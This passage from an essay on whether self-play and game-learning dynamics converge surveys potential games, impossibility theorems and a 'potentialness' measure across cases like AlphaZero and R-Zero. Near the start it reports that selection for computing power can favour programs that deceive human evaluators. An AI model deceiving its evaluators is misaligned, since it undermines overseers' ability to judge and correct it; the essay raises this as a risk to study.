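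He proves that with locking, and with an upper limit on programs' fitness, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value and almost the whole population ends up with a fitness close to it. Suppose that value is 2. Unlocked programs lose at least 10% of their successors to locked lines in each generation, so the unlocked part of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.8. Any locked line with a fitness above 1.8 will eventually outgrow the unlocked part. Locked lines have fixed fitnesses and always breed true, so the simplest version of Fisher's theorem applies to the competition among them. Unlocked programs can still produce locked lines with better designs.

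Without an upper limit on fitness, new programs may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that their useless offspring keep making up a large part of the population. Even convergence to maximum fitness isn't necessarily good for people, because fitness here means success in obtaining computing power. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, evolution will favour deception as well as ability. He suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement could reduce this risk.

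The theorem relies on each program having a fixed fitness, whatever other programs exist. Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out communication between programs and adaptation to one another. If fitness depended on the current mix of programs, locking would no longer guarantee convergence. Locked versions of rock, paper and scissors would each copy themselves exactly, but their shares of the population could still cycle, because a locked design can lose its advantage as the mix changes.

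## What can be known about convergence before the run

Byrnes called AlphaZero's convergence an observation, not something the setup guarantees. For every case so far, we can ask what someone could have proved before the process started and what people learned only by watching it. The table's last column uses the four senses of convergence: the last iterate settles, the time average settles, results improve against a fixed panel, or exploitability falls to zero.

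| Case | What shifts the target | Proved in advance | Observed | Sense of convergence met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The xy game | The other learner's number | Circles in continuous time, spirals out in finite steps, converges with look-ahead | The same | Time average in continuous time; last iterate with look-ahead |
| Generative adversarial networks | The other network | Convergence near an equilibrium, with a gradient penalty | Stable training and better images | Improvement on a fixed measure |
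| Side-blotched lizards | The mix of colours, and the weather | The replicator equation can settle, loop or spiral out | Swings of four to five years | None, though the fitted model settles in constant conditions |
| Yeast | The loss of a toxin | Nothing | Each clone beat the one before, but the last often lost to the first | None against the original ancestor |
| Bacteria and phages | The other species' adaptations | Nothing | An arms race that gave way to fluctuating selection | None |
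| AlphaZero | Its own latest version | Perfect play exists, but nothing about the network | It overtook the leading programs | Fixed panel |
| KataGo | Its own latest version | As for AlphaZero | Superhuman play, with losses to a weak attacker | Fixed panel |
| AlphaStar | A league of current and past agents | Averages converge under exact fictitious play | Grandmaster level | Fixed panel |
| DeepNash | Its own latest version | The damped rule converges in small games | Strong results against people and programs | Fixed panel |
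| Language models with a judge | The model's own latest answers | Convergence of the average or the last policy, for exact tables of probabilities | More wins against a fixed model | Fixed panel |
| R-Zero | The Solver's growing skill | Nothing | Scores rose for three rounds, then fell | None that lasted |

Only the xy game has a proof that covers the whole process as people run it. The other proofs cover simpler versions of the process, or only its behaviour near an equilibrium. More general theorems show which features of a game or a learning rule make convergence provable, and which rule it out.

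### Games in which every improvement counts for everyone

Convergence is easiest to prove in potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced. These games have a function that assigns a number, called the potential, to each joint choice of moves. When one player switches moves, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. If players take turns and switch only when they gain, every switch raises the potential, so they can never return to an earlier joint choice. With finitely many players and moves, the switching must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

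The proof guarantees that players in a potential game eventually stop switching, but they may stop at an outcome that is worse for all of them than where they started. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Switching to defection gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the potential is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. From mutual cooperation, the players reach the maximum potential in two switches and end with 1 each instead of 3.

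Convergence can depend on whether players take turns. Suppose two players each gain 1 if they choose the same one of two moves. This is also a potential game, but if they start on different moves and both switch every round, they will never match. Learners that shift their probabilities gradually can avoid this. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, note that multiplicative weights converge in potential games in both continuous and discrete time, even if players see only the payoffs they receive. In discrete time, the steps must not be too large.

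### Which equilibria attract a learner

In other games, a learner can still settle if some equilibrium attracts it. Giannou and colleagues proved in 2021 which equilibria attract "follow the regularized leader", the family of no-regret learners that includes multiplicative weights. According to *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an equilibrium attracts all nearby play if and only if it is strict, meaning any player who deviates alone does worse. A strict equilibrium can't involve randomising, because a player who mixes two moves at equilibrium must do equally well with either.

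The prisoner's dilemma illustrates why strict equilibria attract. Defection earns at least 1 more than cooperation in every round, so a multiplicative weights learner with a step size of 0.1 multiplies its odds of defecting by at least e^0.1, or about 1.105, each round. If it starts at even odds, its odds of defecting are at least 22,000 to 1 after 100 rounds.

We can see why other equilibria don't attract if we describe each player by the total payoff that each of its moves would have earned so far. These totals determine the player's current probabilities. A move's payoff depends only on what the other players do, so a player's own totals don't directly affect how fast they grow. A small cloud of starting points therefore keeps its volume as it moves, in every game, as Flokas and colleagues showed for continuous time. An attracting mixed equilibrium would have to shrink the cloud to a point,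 but a pure equilibrium can attract without shrinking it. A player approaches certainty only as one move's lead in total payoff grows towards infinity, so the cloud can keep drifting outwards at the same volume.

Matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium, so standard learners can't settle there. The same is true of any game that requires bluffing. The theorem doesn't cover optimistic learners, which extrapolate from the previous step. Legacci and colleagues note that in zero-sum games of this kind, these learners converge quickly with exact information about payoffs but can diverge without it.

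Chess has an optimal policy that uses no randomness, but the equilibrium isn't strict. Two policies that differ only in positions that never arise against the opponent's policy earn the same payoff, as in the two-move game where a player forgot how to answer R. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on one optimal policy, although the learner may still reach the set of optimal policies.

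### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule for adjusting strategies in continuous time guarantees stable convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, even if every game has exactly one equilibrium. Uncoupled rules obey the natural restriction that each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. The result doesn't assume that players are rational or try to improve their payoffs.

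One of their proofs uses a game from James Jordan. Three players each choose one of two moves. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each move half the time.

Suppose player 1 has drifted to choosing the first move 52% of the time, while the others remain at 50%. In a slightly different game, player 3 earns about 1.083 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing from player 1. The only equilibrium of that game has player 1 at 52% and the others at 50%, so a rule that converges to it must leave all three players where they are. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and player 1 can't take player 3's payoffs into account, so player 1 must stay at 52% in the original game too.

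The same argument works for any small drift by any player, so when one player drifts alone, nothing pushes that player back. All the diagonal entries in the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium are therefore 0, and so is their sum, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. That sum would have to be negative for every small disturbance to die away, so the equilibrium can't be stable, whatever the rule.

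The theorem concerns a single rule applied to a whole family of games, so it doesn't show that any particular game is unlearnable. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games among the exceptions, because one player's payoffs in those games give information about the other's. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out convergence in Go, StarCraft II or Stratego. It is more relevant to R-Zero, whose Challenger and Solver have different rewards that don't sum to zero.

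Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. For example, a player could repeat a move if no player changed moves between the two periods and the move was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Play stops changing once the players play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row. This is closer to a blind search than to learning, and it could take extremely long in a large game.

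### A ring of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, removed the restriction on what players know. They found a game in which no deterministic rule, in continuous or discrete time, can meet two conditions. The first is that players who are at an equilibrium stay there. The second is that some measure of progress falls along every path outside the equilibria and has a single value on each connected set of equilibria. The game has two players with three moves each, and its equilibria form a closed ring.

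The proof uses topology, but the idea can be pictured with a film stretched across the ring inside the space of all strategy pairs, which has no holes to prevent this. Every point of the film then moves according to the rule. The edge stays in place because it consists of equilibria. The measure of progress ensures that, after some finite time, the whole film lies inside a thin tube around the ring. But continuous motion can't tear the film, so it still spans the ring and must cross the gap in the middle, which is outside the tube, and this contradiction means that no such rule can exist.

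The 2023 theorem rules out only uniform convergence, the stricter kind in which all points are close to equilibrium by a common time. Milionis and colleagues summarise it too broadly, as showing that in some games any dynamics will fail to reach the equilibria from certain starting points. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that a rule can move points straight towards one chosen equilibrium, which works in every game and from every starting point. Such a rule can slow to a stop at the other equilibria on the ring. Points that start just beside those equilibria then take arbitrarily long to move away, so at any moment some points are still crossing the gap, even though every point converges.

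The game is also exceptional. In almost all two-player games, the equilibria are isolated points, and heading straight for one of them satisfies even the stricter conditions. But the players need to know the equilibrium before they start, and finding one is hard in general, even with two players. It is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast method for solving those.

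Biggar and colleagues therefore suspect that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that no rule whose every step is quick to compute can converge in all games, unless all PPAD problems have fast solutions. This is difficult to prove because a rule with easy steps might still take an astronomical number of them. They proved a version for rules that have an easily computed measure of progress, under a related assumption about complexity. The general question remains open, but it matters less for small two-player zero-sum games, where equilibria are easy to compute.

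### Splitting a game into two parts

General theorems do not determine what will happen in a particular game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to measure how far any finite game is from having a potential. The paper represents the game as a network with one point for each joint choice of moves, and connects two points if they differ in only one player's move. Each connection has an arrow in the direction that player prefers, labelled with the player's gain.

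In matching pennies, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the network is a square. When both coins show heads, the second player gains 2 by switching to tails. The first player then gains 2 by also switching to tails, the second gains 2 by switching back to heads, and the first gains 2 by doing the same. The arrows for these four switches lead round the square. If the gains were differences in height, they would add up to 0 round the loop, but they add up to 8.

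Candogan and colleagues proved that the arrows of every finite game split uniquely into a potential part and a harmonic part, which add up to the original arrows. In the potential part, each arrow's gain is the difference in height between its ends. In the harmonic part, the total gain on the arrows into each point equals the total gain on the arrows out of it. Rock-paper-scissors is purely harmonic, and so is matching pennies, where each corner of the square has a gain of 2 coming in and 2 going out. Payoffs that a player can't influence don't affect the arrows and form a separate "nonstrategic" part.

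A zero-sum game need not be harmonic. If two players each have a good move and a bad one, and the better move wins, the game is zero-sum. But it also has a potential, which rises whenever either player switches to the good move. This game is the finite version of the transitive games in which self-play works.

### Why play returns in harmonic games

Legacci and colleagues proved that in every harmonic game, learners that follow the replicator equation return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often, from almost every interior starting point. Mertikopoulos and colleagues had already shown this for zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. The later result also covers harmonic games that aren't zero-sum, with any number of players.

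The first step is to choose how to measure distance. Suppose a single player has two moves that pay 0 and 1. A height map exists, because putting more weight on the better move always raises the payoff. Yet in ordinary coordinates, the arrows of the replicator equation fail the symmetry test for slopes. Legacci and colleagues solve this with the Shahshahani metric, which stretches distances where a move is rare. With two moves, going from 1% to 2% then counts as about four times as far as going from 50% to 51%. Under this metric, each player following the replicator equation moves in the direction that increases its own payoff fastest.

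Legacci and colleagues show that a game is harmonic exactly when the replicator equation preserves volume, as defined by the same ruler, so a cloud of starting points neither shrinks nor grows. They also find a quantity that stays constant during play. Its level sets are nested closed shells, like the loops in matching pennies, so each path stays on one shell. Because volume is preserved and the paths are confined, recurrence follows as it did for zero-sum games.

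In the smallest harmonic games, such as those with two players and two moves each, the paths are exact loops. The proof applies only to continuous time.

### Potentialness

Most games lie somewhere between the two extremes. Bichler and colleagues define the potentialness of a game as

P = |p| / (|p| + |h|),

where p is the potential part of the arrows, h is the harmonic part, and the length of each is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. In matching pennies, |p| is 0 and |h| is √(4 × 2²) = 4, so P = 0/(0 + 4) = 0. The prisoner's dilemma has no harmonic part, so its potentialness is 1. Bichler and colleagues give 0.94 for the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events.

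They give P = 0.36 for Shapley's game, where fictitious play fails to converge. With payoffs of 0 and 1, the squared gains add up to 12, with 3 from the potential part and 9 from the harmonic part, so P = √3/(√3 + 3), or about 0.366.

A simple family of games shows how potentialness relates to convergence. Each game is matching pennies with an added shared incentive, so that both players gain an extra c when the coins match and lose an extra c when they don't. The potential part has length 4c and the harmonic part still has length 4, so P = c/(1 + c). When c is below 1, the second player still prefers a mismatch, so there is no pure equilibrium. Play under the replicator equation then follows closed loops, even at c = 0.9, where P is 0.47. Once c exceeds 1, and P therefore exceeds 0.5, both players prefer to match. Two strict equilibria appear, and almost every starting point leads to one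 of them.

For two players with two moves each, one can calculate the range of this threshold. Let m be the average gain per arrow in one direction round the square, counting opposing arrows as negative. The harmonic part has length 2m. The game has no pure equilibrium if every arrow points the same way round. If any arrow points the other way, two arrows meet at some corner, which is a strict equilibrium. The smallest potential part that can reverse an arrow has length 2m/√3, and the largest that can leave all the arrows pointing the same way round has length 2m√3. Leaving ties aside, a game with potentialness below about 0.37 therefore never has a strict equilibrium, and one above about 0.63 always does.

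Bichler and colleagues found similar thresholds in larger games. They generated a million random games for each of several sizes and ran a multiplicative weights learner with shrinking steps for up to 2,000 iterations. The learner rarely converged in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. The convergence rates they plot include only games with at least one strict equilibrium, since the learner can't converge to anything else.

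They also tested economic games, including the all-pay auction, in which even the losing bidders pay. Its potentialness was very low and the learner failed to converge. When each bidder's valuation was private, the potentialness rose, a pure equilibrium appeared and the learner converged to it. The experimenters also split each auction into its two parts and recombined them in different proportions. In every case, the learner began to converge at the potentialness where a strict equilibrium first appeared.

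This limits how useful potentialness is as a forecast. In a small game, one can find any strict equilibria directly by checking each joint choice. Potentialness adds a rough idea of how many starting points lead to a strict equilibrium if one exists, but that number varied considerably among games with similar potentialness.

### What happens as games grow

As random games gain players or moves, their average potentialness falls and the values vary less. With many moves per player, potentialness approaches 1/(1 + √(N − 1)) for N players, which is 0.5 for two players, 0.41 for three and 0.25 for ten. Large random two-player games therefore almost all have values near 0.5, so the measure is uninformative for them.

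Zero-sum games, the usual setting for self-play, have much lower values. If two players have n moves each and the payoffs are random, the typical value is about 1/(1 + √(n − 1)), or 0.25 for 10 moves and 0.09 for 100. Strict equilibria also become very rare. With 10 moves each, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,000 has one. Without the zero-sum condition, the chance that a random game has a pure equilibrium approaches 63% as the number of moves grows.

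Real games, however, aren't randomly generated. Chess has an optimal policy that uses no randomness, despite its enormous number of policies, so its potentialness can't be guessed from its size, and nobody can calculate it. The largest games for which Bichler and colleagues report computing times had three players with 12 moves each or four with 7 each. They tested one family of learners and no neural networks.

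Extending the method to networks raises mathematical problems as well as computational ones. Zhou and colleagues found that when players adjust continuous parameters without limits, the harmonic part vanishes and two different splits are possible, depending on which part one wants to keep exact. Their theorems also require payoffs with a finite total size over the whole space, a condition that even the xy game doesn't meet.

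### Three grades of claim

A claim about convergence can have three levels of support. It is derived if it follows from the game, the update rule and the learner's capacity together. It is predicted if someone measures the structure of the game or of early results and forecasts what training will do. It is observed if people know it only from running the process.

A derivation needs all three ingredients, because changing any one of them can change the outcome. For example, extragradient steps or an added inward pull make the xy game converge. A learner with too little capacity may cycle even in a game that has a perfect policy.

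| Self-play case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The xy game and matching pennies | Derived | The proofs cover the exact game, rule and strategies |
| TD-Gammon | Observed | The explanation based on dice came after its success |
| AlphaZero | Observed | No proof covers its network, and the spinning-top hypothesis came later |
| JiangJun in Chinese chess | Predicted, weakly | Cycles in human games suggested training against past versions, which then did better |
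| KataGo | Observed | It improved against ordinary opponents, but attacks showed high exploitability |
| AlphaStar and OpenAI Five | Observed | The theory of fictitious play doesn't cover their approximate responses |
| DeepNash and Ataraxos | Observed | DeepNash's proof covers only exact policies in small games |
| Core War warriors | Observed | Larger pools of past champions reduced cycles in the experiments |
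| SPPO and Nash-MD on language models | Observed | The proofs assume a separate probability for every possible answer |
| R-Zero and R-Diverse | Observed | The game isn't zero-sum, and no known theorem covers the loop |

Including JiangJun here is generous, because the measurements pointed to a better training method but did not show in advance whether the program would converge. Byrnes's description of AlphaZero is correct, although in the same game a learner with enough capacity and time to find best responses from every position would have been guaranteed to converge.

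A researcher could make real predictions with little effort by playing early versions of a program against one another. Each pair can be scored by the logarithm of the odds of winning, one of the measures that Balduzzi and colleagues use. In the resulting table, each version's average score gives the potential part, and the remainder is the harmonic part. In the earlier made-up tables, the arms race has a potentialness of 1 and the first four versions of the cycle have 0. The researcher could publish the table's potentialness early in training, forecast whether later versions will beat all the earlier ones, and then check the forecast.

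Such a forecast would apply only to opponents like those in the table. For example, versions of KataGo could have had a potentialness close to 1 when played against each other, but that value would not have helped anyone predict the ring attack.
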